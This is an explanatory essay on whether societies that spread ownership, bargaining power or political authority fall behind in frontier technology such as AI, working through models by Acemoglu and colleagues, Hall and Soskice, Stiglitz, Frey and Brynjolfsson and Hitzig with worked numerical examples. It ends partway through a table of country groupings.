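# Do decentralized political economies fall behind at the technological frontier?

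## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A decentralized political economy spreads ownership, bargaining power or political authority widely. The technological frontier is the best technology that exists anywhere at a given time. Political economists have long asked whether a society that spreads power can work at the frontier or has to borrow from less equal societies. The economist Friedrich von Hayek wrote that an egalitarian society could advance by applying other people's discoveries, but that "its progress would be essentially parasitical". *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) opens with this passage and turns the idea into a formal model.

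Artificial intelligence has revived the question, because a few companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems. The official American version of the argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. The council ties American "AI dominance" to innovation, infrastructure and deregulation. It compares more than $470 billion of private AI investment in the United States between 2013 and 2024 with roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union. The council's argument is about rules and money, while the broader claim is also about ownership.

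### The causal chain

Spelled out, the claim has three steps:

1. Concentrated ownership (control of firms or key assets by few people or companies) and lightly constrained markets produce more risk capital, faster decisions and larger rewards for success.
2. Risk capital, fast decisions and large rewards produce frontier AI.
3. Societies that spread power more widely have less of all three, so they fall behind.

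The standard example in arguments about European risk capital is DeepMind, an AI laboratory founded in Britain in 2010. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, it sold itself to Google in 2014 after struggling to raise money from cautious European investors. One sale is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether those investors were too timid or had worse odds of a good return. *Why Europe doesn’t have a Tesla*, an essay by Pieter Garicano in Works in Progress, supports the second explanation. It reports that the median European venture fund earned about five percentage points less a year than its American counterpart between 1998 and 2022, so investors may have had good reason to hold back.

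Fast decisions depend partly on who holds the votes. Fortune (2015) reported that Mark Zuckerberg credited Facebook's dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others, with letting him keep control without owning a majority of the stock. Speed also depends on how easily a company can move or dismiss staff. In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) examined about 250 restructuring plans at listed companies and put the cost of laying off one employee at 31 months of average salary in Germany and 7 in the United States. For a project with a 10 percent chance of failure, that 24-month difference adds an expected 2.4 months' pay per worker; at 80 percent, it adds about 19. The same law therefore adds little to the expected cost of a new version of an old engine but much more to that of a project likely to fail. A post on the economics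 blog Conversable Economist (2026) applies the argument to AI, where European employment law supposedly makes it nearly impossible to shift money and staff quickly.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the gap in rewards between successful and unsuccessful entrepreneurs drives innovation. They say explicitly that overall inequality and the lack of a safety net for the poor are not the relevant factors. On this account, a country could tax inheritances heavily and insure its workers generously and still reward successful founders enough to drive innovation.

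Each step is open to dispute. On the first, risk capital need not come from rich individuals. The economist Philippe Aghion, interviewed in DW's *AI* (2026), wants Europe to draw more on pension funds, which pool the savings of millions of people. Frey (2025) disputes the second step in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, arguing that breakthroughs come from many independent experimenters and that concentration tends to stifle them. Part of Frey's case relied on large language models' poor scores on a reasoning test called ARC, which are now out of date, but the historical part doesn't depend on them. The third step is logically the weakest. Even if concentrated ownership reliably produces frontier AI, other societies must lag only if nothing else can supply the same capital, speed and rewards.

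### Three kinds of decentralization

"Decentralized" often refers to decisions. Frey uses the word for economies in which many firms try different things without asking permission, and by that standard Silicon Valley is a model of decentralization. But a market economy can disperse decisions while concentrating ownership. The poorer half of American households held 1.1 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) puts the richest 1 percent's share of all household wealth at 31.7 percent in late 2025. These figures slightly understate the concentration, since they describe who has a claim on profits, and voting control can be narrower still.

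Bargaining power between firms and workers is separate from ownership, and Sweden is the clearest case. According to Högfeldt's *The History and Politics of Corporate Ownership in Sweden* (2005), Social Democrats had governed for all but nine years since 1932, and union members had strong job protection and seats on company boards. Yet a small elite of old families and professional managers controlled the largest listed firms through dual-class shares and pyramids (chains of holding companies in which a modest stake at the top controls the votes below). Högfeldt argues that this happened because of Social Democratic policy. Tax rules favored retained profits and borrowing over new share issues, so established firms seldom had to sell shares to outsiders and the families kept control. Swedish engineering is therefore not evidence that dispersed ownership works, though it may well be evidence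 about strong unions.

Political authority can vary independently of both. China has one ruling party and no competitive national elections, but Xu, in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, calls it a "regionally decentralized authoritarian system," in which Beijing controls appointments while local governments run most of the economy. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million official documents. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that 82 percent of the policies in local governments' portfolios began as local initiatives, although central control has tightened sharply since 2013.

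The claim could be true of one kind of decentralization but not another. For example, evidence that costly layoffs deter risky projects concerns bargaining power, so it doesn't apply to an economy in which pension funds own the companies and employers can dismiss people freely.

Concentrated ownership also differs from a concentrated market. Nvidia supplies about 92 percent of the specialized chips used to train large AI models, according to Frey, but it is a listed company with very many shareholders.

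### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train the network by having it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the parameters slightly after each error. They then train it further on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer.

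Training is expensive because it repeats arithmetic operations so many times. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment of data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion fragments, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take some 1,900 years to do that, so a developer who wants the result in five weeks needs about 20,000 such chips, wired together and running without interruption. People in the field call this computing capacity compute, and its use has grown very fast. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, took about 4,000 times the compute of the best image-recognition system of 2012. Six years after AlphaGo, Google's mathematics model Minerva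 took more than 1,400 times as much compute as AlphaGo had.

Compute on this scale requires capital. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $650 billion on data centers in 2026, according to DW. That is more than the council's total for private American AI investment over the twelve years to 2024, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and data centers serve customers as well as train models. Training also requires specialists, who are scarce because much of their knowledge comes from having run such systems before. Arthur Mensch worked at Google before co-founding Mistral, the best-known European developer.

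Large fixed costs of this kind make the claim more plausible for AI than for most technologies, because somebody has to gather a great deal of money in one place. But a state, a consortium or a group of pension funds can also do that, so the need for concentrated resources does not by itself show that ownership must be concentrated.

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify these open-weight models. A country can therefore use a strong model without having paid to train it, but this does not give it the staff or the compute to train the next one.

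### Three senses of falling behind

A society can fall behind by having a lower level of technology, by improving more slowly, or by reaching each point later. The first and third are two descriptions of the same gap when leader and follower improve at the same rate. If the follower's technology stands at a fraction $\lambda$ of the leader's, and the frontier grows at a continuous rate $g$, then the lag in time is

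$$T = \frac{\ln(1/\lambda)}{g}$$

A follower at 80 percent of the frontier's level is about eleven years behind if the frontier advances 2 percent a year, but about four months behind if the frontier doubles every year. A short lag can therefore mean a large difference in level if the field moves fast, and a long lag may hardly matter if it moves slowly.

Slower growth is the more serious way to fall behind, because the gap then widens without limit. Acemoglu and colleagues don't predict this, because in their model followers end up poorer but grow at the leader's rate in the long run. That fits Hayek's remark that such countries "need not lag very far behind". Works in Progress reports that incomes in the six founding members of the European Union were 10 percent below American ones in 2000 and are 20 percent below today, which means their growth was slower by roughly half a percentage point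 a year. This could be the start of a permanent divergence or a one-time fall to a lower relative level, and a quarter of a century is too short to tell which. DW reports a much larger gap, with American output per person nearly twice the EU's, probably because its comparison covers all 27 members and doesn't adjust for lower European prices.

All of this concerns invention, or at least mixes it with diffusion, the spread and productive use of a technology after its invention. The two can be decades apart. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the American productivity gain of the 1990s came from technological investments of the 1970s and 1980s. A country that trains no frontier models might still use them well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that the EU, with its tradition of social insurance and employment protection, may absorb job losses from AI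 with less social tension than the United States. This is still conjecture, but it shows why a lag in building models does not determine who gains from them. In Carvalho's darker scenario, however, AI companies withhold critical applications from countries they disfavor, so a lag in invention becomes a lag in use.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show that the chain of reasoning is consistent, and under which assumptions, but not how large the effect is. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that linking technological change to financial reward is a simplification, and that many important innovations occurred without large financial incentives.

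Comparisons of patents and exports show what countries specialize in, across many industries and decades. They are weak evidence about causes, and the measures can mislead. Frey describes Chinese officials chasing patent counts and flooding the registries with low-value filings. AI developers also keep much of their best work secret, so patent counts miss it.

Studies that compare firms before and after a change in the law come closest to isolating a cause, because the firms on either side of the change often share a country, a currency and a customer base. But researchers usually estimate the effect on the average firm, while a handful of very unusual firms set the frontier. Such studies also tend to miss companies that leave the country. Bird, a Dutch messaging company, moved to New York, Singapore and Dubai after employees complained that it had no works council, the elected staff body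 that Dutch law requires above 50 employees.

One society with powerful unions or public ownership that led the world in some technology is enough to refute the claim that such societies must fall behind, but not the claim that they usually do. Historical cases are also easy to cherry-pick. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human into orbit and then missed the computer revolution, so the same institutions can be used as evidence for either side, depending on the technology chosen.

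The record of frontier AI itself bears most directly on the claim. It is also short, and it covers very few countries.

### Few countries and many differences

In *AI power play*, Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) count 40 foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) produced in the United States, 15 in China and three in all of Europe. Statistically, this is a sample of two or three political economies.

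The United States, the leader, also differs from the rest in nearly everything. It is very rich, has a huge domestic market under one federal legal order, and attracts founders from abroad. Works in Progress cites an estimate that about 11 percent of American technology startups have a European co-founder. The United States also issues the currency in which much of the world saves, which makes capital cheaper. Its military has financed risky research since 1958 through DARPA, which played an important part in creating the internet. Aghion attributes Europe's lag to several of these factors (research funding, venture capital and the lack of a DARPA) and says little about ownership. China is similar in size but differs from the United States in most other respects. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) traces American scale to private capital, cloud companies and a large federal research base, and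 Chinese scale to state-guided investment and manufacturing depth.

Adding smaller countries helps only a little, because the sample is still small. Coatanlem and Coste find a strong negative correlation between layoff costs and business research in technology and biotechnology across the United States and about ten European countries. With eleven observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Controlling for five rival causes at once leaves only four degrees of freedom, too few to separate their effects. Individual companies can also strongly affect a small country's figures. Switzerland, where layoffs cost 2 to 3 months' pay, has the highest research intensity in the sample, at 3 percent of GDP, and is home to the drug makers Roche and Novartis. Neither Switzerland nor Denmark, the other country where restructuring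 is cheap, has produced a leading AI developer, so flexible labor law is evidently not enough to produce one.

Comparing two well-chosen places can be more informative than running a regression. Garicano compares Europe with California, which also has high taxes, expensive housing and energy, and heavy procedure, yet produced Tesla and the self-driving taxi company Waymo. This weakens those four explanations for Europe's lag. The comparison doesn't test whether the dollar, the size of the American market or the Pentagon explains it, because California shares those advantages with the rest of the United States.

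Countries are also not independent observations. DeepMind's researchers work largely in London but its owner is American, so whether Britain counts as being at the frontier depends on whether research is classified by location or by ownership. And if Hayek was right about borrowing, the egalitarian followers owe part of their success to the leader. Their record would then be a poor guide to how they would do without the leader, or to how much frontier research they would do if the leader did less.

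## What economic theory predicts

### Institutions and kinds of innovation

The best-known explanation of why rich countries excel at different technologies comes from Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), which starts with the company. A company has to raise money, bargain over wages, find people with the right skills, deal with suppliers and rivals, and get its employees to share what they know. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, it does so mainly through competitive markets, formal contracts and orders from managers. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Sweden, it relies more on lasting relationships with banks, unions and other companies. Real economies lie between these two pure types.

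Hall and Soskice connect these differences to two kinds of innovation. Radical innovation produces entirely new products or major changes in how things are made, while incremental innovation makes continuous small improvements. Each of a company's relationships pushes it toward one or the other.

In an economy with large stock markets and easy takeovers, for example, a company can buy a new technology by buying the firm that owns it, and venture capital funds back scientists who want to start their own firms. But shareholders who can sell at any moment watch current profits closely. Banks and long-term owners, who know a company from the inside, will support it through a bad year, which suits products that improve slowly over decades.

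A company entering an unfamiliar field needs people it doesn't yet employ and may have to let them go if the project fails, so easy dismissal makes the attempt cheaper. Job security helps with small improvements, because workers who are hard to dismiss have less to fear from suggesting changes that make their own tasks unnecessary.

Workers' training depends on how long they expect to stay with an employer. Those who expect frequent changes of employer acquire general skills that they can take with them. In Germany, employers' associations and unions run apprenticeships in industry-specific skills, and workers trained this way notice possible refinements that a newcomer would miss.

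Companies that deal with each other at arm's length can license one another's inventions and hire away one another's staff, which spreads new ideas quickly. Long collaboration with suppliers and customers spreads improvements through a whole industry, but it also ties a company to its existing partners and products.

The last element is top-down management. An American chief executive can redirect a company without asking the workforce, while a German one usually needs the agreement of works councils, employee representatives on the supervisory board and major shareholders. This slows sharp changes of direction, though employees may carry them out more willingly once they have agreed.

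These institutions are complementary in Hall and Soskice's sense, meaning that the presence of one raises the return to another. For example, an employer can credibly promise long careers only if its investors tolerate a few years of low profits. A government that changes a single rule may therefore achieve little, which could be why neither Denmark nor Switzerland has a leading AI developer despite cheap layoffs.

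The theory predicts that countries will specialize, and a country can be at the frontier in the industries it specializes in. Liberal economies should do best in software, biotechnology and semiconductors, and coordinated ones in machine tools, consumer durables and specialized transport equipment. Researchers who have tested this pattern with patent data disagree about whether it exists. Predicting that liberal economies will lead in AI also requires assuming that frontier AI is a radical innovation. That is plausible for the basic inventions, but much of the later progress has come from repeatedly refining data, chips and training methods, which seems closer to the kind of work in which coordinated economies like Germany specialize.

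Hall and Soskice link radical innovation to weak bargaining power for workers and strong authority for managers, whoever owns the shares. Their theory does not predict that concentrated ownership helps. Dispersed shareholders are typical of liberal market economies, while large, long-term owners are typical of coordinated ones.

### Why the United States differs from Britain

Britain is also a liberal market economy, but it has not led a wave of new technology since the Industrial Revolution. Soskice (2020), in *The American Knowledge Economy*, therefore treats the United States as a special case. In this account, the United States led three waves: the science-based industries of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mass production from the 1920s, and information technology from the 1980s. Soskice calls a country in this role a *driver*. *The United States as Radical Innovation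 Driver* (2021) defines a driver as a country that carries a wave through society, typically from research to the rapid growth of giant companies.

Soskice attributes American leadership to four institutions:

- research universities and corporate laboratories that compete with each other and answer to no central authority;
- many independent and lightly regulated sources of finance, able to take high risks;
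- companies that can grow very large, in a big domestic market where states and cities cannot protect local producers;
- a market for professionals in which people move easily between employers, start new firms, and recover their standing after a failure.

Several of these institutions grew out of dispersed political authority. In the late nineteenth century the federal government had little administrative capacity, so states, cities and private trustees built the universities. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to endow colleges of agriculture and engineering. Local politicians blocked nationwide banks, and a 1927 law formally prohibited branches across state lines, which left the country with many separate pools of money. Britain was far more centralized. Its government standardized the universities, and its central bank kept close control of finance. As a result, although British scientists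 made brilliant discoveries, American companies more often turned them into large-scale production.

Parts of this account fit the claim that lightly constrained markets produce frontier technology. Soskice counts loose financial regulation among the causes, along with weak unions, except between the late 1930s and the 1970s. But that period covers most of the mass-production wave, which the United States led with a unionized and relatively egalitarian economy. Soskice also credits the federal government with a large role, through military research, highways and medical science, and attributes some of the slowdown in American innovation after 2000 to its retreat from basic research. In Soskice's view, the political push for a smaller state may have reduced the country's capacity for radical innovation.

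An explanation fitted to one country is hard to test, since any lasting feature of American life could be cited as a cause. Soskice tentatively suggests that China has functional equivalents of these institutions, such as competitive research, flexible finance and state support for giant technology companies. If so, very different political systems can have institutions that serve the same functions.

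### A model of leaders and followers

Hall and Soskice analyze each country's institutions separately. In the model of Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, one country's best choice depends on what the others do, because inventions spread across borders. The first version, a 2012 working paper titled *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, contrasts "cutthroat" capitalism, where success pays far more than failure, with "cuddly" capitalism, where everyone receives the same income.

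Call a country's stock of technological know-how $N_j$ and the world frontier $N$. Everyone in the country tries to invent something. With hard work the chance of success is $q_1$, and without it the chance is $q_0$, which is lower. Each success adds new ideas, and it adds more of them if the country is far behind, because there is more unused knowledge to build on. Know-how then grows at the rate

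$$\frac{\dot N_j}{N_j} = q\,\eta\left(\frac{N}{N_j}\right)^{\phi}$$

where $q$ is whichever chance of success applies, $\eta$ measures how much a success contributes, and $\phi$ is the strength of catch-up.

Because nobody can observe how hard an inventor works, the only way to induce effort is to pay successful people more than unsuccessful ones, which exposes everybody to risk. A government that cares about its citizens' welfare therefore faces a tradeoff between faster invention and insuring them against that risk.

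The leader is at the frontier, so $N_j = N$ and its growth rate is simply $g = q_1\eta$. A follower that chooses equality has the lower chance of success, $q_0$, and at first it falls behind. As it does so, the ratio $N/N_j$ rises and borrowing becomes more productive, until the follower is growing as fast as the leader. The gap then stops widening. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

$$q_0\,\eta\left(\frac{N}{N_j}\right)^{\phi} = q_1\,\eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{N_j}{N} = \left(\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right)^{1/\phi}$$

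Putting this level into the earlier formula for a lag in time gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(q_1/q_0)}{\phi\, g}$$

(Both versions of the article in places give the follower's level as $q_0/q_1$, which is right only when $\phi = 1$.)

If the leader chose equality as the follower does, it would permanently slow the advance of the frontier and the growth of every country that borrows from it. A follower that gives up equality gains a higher level of income, but its long-run growth stays the same because the leader sets it. If people are risk-averse enough, the follower prefers insurance to higher income while the leader prefers growth, so identical countries can end up with different institutions.

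In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, strong unions limit how much more entrepreneurs can earn from success than from failure. If two countries start at the same level and unions in one rule out steep rewards, the other becomes the technological leader, because otherwise neither would advance the frontier at full speed. The unionized country ends up technologically behind, but its people are better off than the leader's because they have insurance and also benefit from growth driven by the leader's innovation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as exporting a domestic conflict, since the unsuccessful entrepreneurs in the other country lose out.

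### A worked example

Suppose high effort gives a 10 percent chance of success and low effort gives 6 percent, with $\phi = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$. The leader grows by 0.10 × 0.2, or 2 percent a year. A follower with full equality settles at 60 percent of the leader's level, about 25.5 years behind, and then also grows by 2 percent a year. If the leader also chose full equality, growth everywhere would drop to 1.2 percent.

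The gap would open slowly. A country that started equal to the leader would still be at 93 percent of the leader's level after ten years and at 84 percent after twenty-five. Even a large eventual gap would be hard to detect in a decade of data.

The result depends heavily on how easily ideas travel. With $\phi = 2$, the same follower would settle at 77 percent, about 13 years behind. With $\phi = 0.5$, it would settle at 36 percent, 51 years behind. If leading companies became better at keeping their methods secret, equality would put followers further behind.

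The size of the reward gap depends on how much people dislike risk and effort. Let $\theta$ measure risk aversion and $\gamma$ the share of time that hard work uses up. To induce effort, success must pay at least $A$ times as much as failure, where

$$A = \left(1 + \frac{1-(1-\gamma)^{1-\theta}}{q_1(1-\gamma)^{1-\theta} - q_0}\right)^{1/(1-\theta)}$$

With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this comes to about 6.1. The successful tenth of the population earns roughly four times the average income, and everybody else earns about two-thirds of it. A union cap of eight to one would not reduce innovation, because it allows the required 6.1, but a cap of five to one would eliminate the incentive to innovate.

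With these numbers, the follower would do better with a compromise than with full equality. In the 2017 version, a country can offer steep rewards to some entrepreneurs and insure the rest. If the follower's government discounts the future at 3 percent a year, it would eventually expose a little over half of its entrepreneurs to risk and settle at about 82 percent of the leader's level. It would then stay about ten years behind the leader, compared with 25 years under full equality.

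Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the key quantities from the growth of 20 rich countries relative to the United States between 1970 and 2005. Their estimates, $\phi = 0.51$ and $q_0/q_1 = 0.82$, put followers at 68 percent of the leader's level and 18.5 years behind. Varying the ratio alone by one standard error gives lags from 13 to 25 years. More seriously, they assumed in advance that all 20 countries had chosen full equality among entrepreneurs. The exercise therefore shows how large the effect would be if the theory were right, but it can't show that differences in reward caused the gap.

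### What the model leaves out

The model's "cutthroat" leader has no concentrated ownership in the usual sense. Each person lives for an instant, and the rights to existing inventions pass to random members of the next generation, so fortunes never accumulate and founders never control companies for decades. Widely held shares would be compatible with the leader's incentives as long as a successful inventor still earned several times as much as an unsuccessful one.

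The 2012 paper links innovation to more inequality, more poverty and a weaker safety net. By 2017 Acemoglu and colleagues had narrowed this to inequality among entrepreneurs. But the equations hardly changed, and everyone in the model is an entrepreneur, so the narrower reading is consistent with the mathematics but doesn't follow from it.

The model also excludes public research by assumption. In the example, suppose the government of a fully equal country raised the success rate from 6 to 8 percent by paying for laboratories and training scientists. The country would settle at 80 percent of the leader's level, and its lag would shrink from 25.5 years to about 11. At 10 percent, the gap would disappear. Whether public spending can raise the success rate this much is an empirical question.

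The model assumes that all countries are the same size. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if size varied, growth would depend on the leader's size, and the largest country might want to lead because a small leader would push the frontier more slowly. In that case, Sweden might not replace the United States as leader even if it adopted the steepest rewards in the world.

In the basic version of the model, a single country moves the frontier. The asymmetry survives when several countries contribute, as long as the most advanced count for much more than the rest. If contributions simply added up, there would be no reason for one country to specialize in leading. If two countries were advancing the frontier equally, either could choose equality without slowing world growth much, because the other would continue to innovate. The conclusion that America can't become like Scandinavia without substantially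 slowing world growth therefore depends on there being no second leader.

Inventors' rewards also depend less on their own country's rules than they seem to. Acemoglu and colleagues offer the drug industry as an illustration. American prices are high because the government largely left them alone, other rich countries control theirs, and everyone uses the resulting medicines. In 2006 American drug companies spent 21.8 percent of sales on research, compared with 10.4 percent in Germany and 11.1 percent in Sweden. But British companies spent 23.1 percent despite price controls at home. The figures are erratic from year to year, but Britain may be an exception because its companies can sell in America at American prices. Inventors respond to rewards in the markets they can reach, and an AI company in Stockholm can likewise sell to customers in New York.

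### Stiglitz's reply and the value of a safety net

Stiglitz (2015) makes the most direct criticism in *Leaders and followers*, objecting that the results are "hard-wired into the model". If one assumes that bigger rewards produce more effort and that effort produces inventions, a country with bigger rewards must invent more. Stiglitz points out that a model with the opposite result is just as easy to write, and he has written one.

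Scientists may care more about peer recognition than about money. Large rewards can also attract talented people to the wrong fields. Many gifted Americans went into finance, where Stiglitz thinks much of the innovation consisted of better ways to exploit customers and avoid regulation. Strong patents may encourage individual inventors but make it harder for others to build on their inventions. The American lead could also owe more to government than to fierce competition. The federal government financed about 30 percent of the country's research and development in 2011, and more than half of its basic research. Stiglitz suggests that the most innovative American company of the twentieth century was the regulated telephone monopoly, which was largely protected from competition and funded its research from telephone charges.

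Stiglitz accepts that some countries could persistently lead while others follow, and builds a model of such a world. In it, catching up requires large investments in learning, so a country may sensibly decide to stay behind. But the leader in this model need not be the less egalitarian country. Stiglitz argues that we should expect a leader to have good public education, heavy public investment and social insurance.

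The argument about insurance reverses the mechanism in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Everyone in that model is automatically an entrepreneur alongside an ordinary job, so nobody has to decide whether to leave a secure job to start a company. Insurance can therefore only reduce how hard people try.

The worked example can be extended to the decision to start a venture. Suppose someone with the same risk aversion has a secure job that pays 100. A new venture would pay 1,200 with a 10 percent chance and 20 otherwise, for an average of 138. With $\theta = 0.5$, people value income by its square root, so the job is worth 10 to her. The venture is worth 7.1 after subtracting the extra effort it takes, so she stays in her job. Now suppose the government taxes successful founders until they keep 660, and uses the money to guarantee 80 to those who fail. The venture is then worth 10.1, and she starts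 it. Success still pays more than eight times as much as failure, well above the ratio of 6.1 needed to make hard work worthwhile.

So a safety net can increase innovation without removing the reward for success. But if it were generous enough to push the ratio below 6.1, founders would have no reason to exert themselves. In the 2017 version, Acemoglu and colleagues accept that better insurance might lead entrepreneurs to take more risks, and leave the question to future research.

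Taxes can work in a similar way if the state shares losses as well as gains. Suppose an investment of 100 will either gain 60 or lose 40. A 50 percent tax that also refunds half of any loss turns this into a gain of 30 or a loss of 20. An investor who was happy with the original gamble can now put in 200 and face the same risk, while society gets twice as much risky investment. This depends on the refund, because a founder whose failed company has no profits to deduct its losses from bears the whole loss, but would have paid tax on a gain.

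Stiglitz's argument shows more convincingly that the opposite conclusion is possible than that it is true. The Nordic countries have the policies he recommends for a leader, but that doesn't establish that they lead in anything. Still, the exchange shows that we cannot conclude from generous unemployment benefits or high taxes on the rich alone that a country will innovate less.

### Hayek and decentralized search

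Hayek's remark that egalitarian progress is parasitical concerns who pays for new knowledge. In 1945 he had made a more famous argument, that the people who have the relevant knowledge should make economic decisions. As *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025) recounts, he was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could ever have the information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place," such as which truck is about to make a half-empty journey. Such knowledge changes constantly, and the people who have it often can't put it into words.

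The argument from local knowledge favors spreading out decisions, and it applies to a very large company as much as to a ministry. It doesn't settle who should own businesses, because a worker-owned firm that sets its own prices uses local knowledge just as a family firm does, though it may find it harder to raise capital.

Frey extends the argument from the use of existing knowledge to the search for new knowledge. When a country is catching up, people there know roughly what to build because others have already built it. Banks, ministries and large companies can then coordinate investment, as they did in much of Western Europe after the war. At the frontier, nobody knows which approach will work, so it helps to have many people try different ones without needing the same committee's approval. Frey argues that this is why institutions that served postwar Europe well became an obstacle when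 computers arrived. He gives the Soviet Union and Japan as further examples.

If 20 independent teams each have a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. A single project with the same total budget would need a 64 percent chance to do as well. But if the teams all follow the same idea, they will tend to fail together, and the extra attempts add little. Splitting the budget 20 ways may also leave every team with too little money for a serious attempt, which is a real problem in frontier AI because fixed costs are high. A society may have to choose between many cheap experiments and a few expensive ones, and the right mix depends on whether the next advance comes from a new idea or from more compute.

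Frey's policy conclusions are mostly about competition. They include limits on noncompete clauses (contracts that stop employees from joining or founding a rival) and antitrust enforcement of the kind that split up AT&T, the telephone monopoly that Stiglitz praises. Frey and Stiglitz could both be right if a protected monopoly was good at basic research and outsiders were better at finding uses for the results.

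Frey's account of catch-up differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a country far from the frontier gains most from steep rewards for success because it has the most technology to borrow. It can turn to social insurance once it is close, which is how they interpret the paths of South Korea and Taiwan. In Frey's account, coordination works in the early stage, and a country must loosen control at the frontier. The two views are compatible only because Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned with rewards, while Frey is concerned with who makes decisions. A government could direct investment from the center while letting successful companies earn a great deal, and later leave investment decisions to companies while limiting what the successful ones earn.

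### Whether AI weakens Hayek's argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to Hayek's case if machines can collect and use knowledge that used to be local. They imagine a headquarters and two local managers, each running a business such as a café. No contract can cover every eventuality, so people put more effort into a business they control. A manager who owns the café has a reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes, because that knowledge remains valuable even if the deal with headquarters breaks down.

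Central control has the advantage of coordination. Let $m$ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let $a$ be the share of that value which the manager could realize alone. Central ownership is certain to be better when

$$m > 1 + 3a$$

If managers could realize a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the return to their effort by more than 60 percent to justify headquarters owning the cafés. Hayek's point about local knowledge limits this case further. If managers cannot pass on what they know, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café it doesn't know how to run, and the managers should own their cafés.

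AI removes the restriction to the extent that it turns such knowledge into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the examples of digitized records, systems that learn from experts' conversations and eye movements, and patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper could notice. AI also lets headquarters attend to more things at once. With 100 cafés, $m = 2$ and $a = 0.2$, their condition for central ownership holds once headquarters can keep track of 61 of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to lead to larger companies, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. In an early case, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

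They also list forces on the other side. Some decisions must be made faster than a message can travel, some situations are too rare to appear in the data, and people may want a human judge or doctor even when a machine would do the job as well. The second force is the least likely to last, because they also expect AI systems to get better at learning from a few examples.

A more lasting limit is that their model is about running existing businesses. Headquarters can collect what café managers know, but it can't collect knowledge of which research idea will work, because nobody has that knowledge yet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may remain better in periods of turbulence and innovation, which describes the frontier fairly well. AI could therefore undermine Hayek's argument about planning while leaving Frey's argument about search mostly intact. That might change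 if AI systems took over research. One company could then pursue hundreds of approaches at once, although the approaches would share an owner, a budget and probably many assumptions.

Better central planning would not necessarily favor private owners. The headquarters in the model could belong to a family, a pension fund, a cooperative or a state. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite writers who see the internal systems of giant corporations as possible infrastructure for socialism. If AI solves the problem that Hayek thought insoluble, it removes one of the main objections to public ownership while also strengthening the largest companies.

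## Comparisons of countries by patents and trade

Hall and Soskice supported their theory by comparing the European patents of American and German inventors in 1983–84 and 1993–94 across 30 technology classes. The two countries had nearly opposite specializations. Germany was strong in machinery and transport, while the United States was strong in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications.

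Researchers usually measure a country's specialization in a patent class by dividing the class's share of the country's patents by its share of the world's patents. If biotechnology accounts for 6 percent of a country's patents and 4 percent of the world's, the index is 1.5.

A comparison of two countries can't show that institutions caused the difference, since the United States and Germany differ in many other ways. Hall and Soskice also used patents only to identify which industries each country worked in, and assumed that inventions in some industries are radical and in others incremental. *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies* (Meelen, Herrmann and Faber, 2017) cites an analysis in which only 5.75 percent of biotechnology patents were radical, compared with 2.76 percent of patents for engines and their parts. At those rates,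 a country that moved a tenth of its patenting from engines to biotechnology would raise its share of radical patents by only 0.3 percentage points. An industry's character also changes with age, because radical inventions tend to come early and refinements later.

### Which countries belong in which group

Hall and Soskice placed most rich countries in one of two groups and left six in an ambiguous position:

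| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Liberal | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland |
| Coordinated | Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Austria |
| Ambiguous | France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Turkey |

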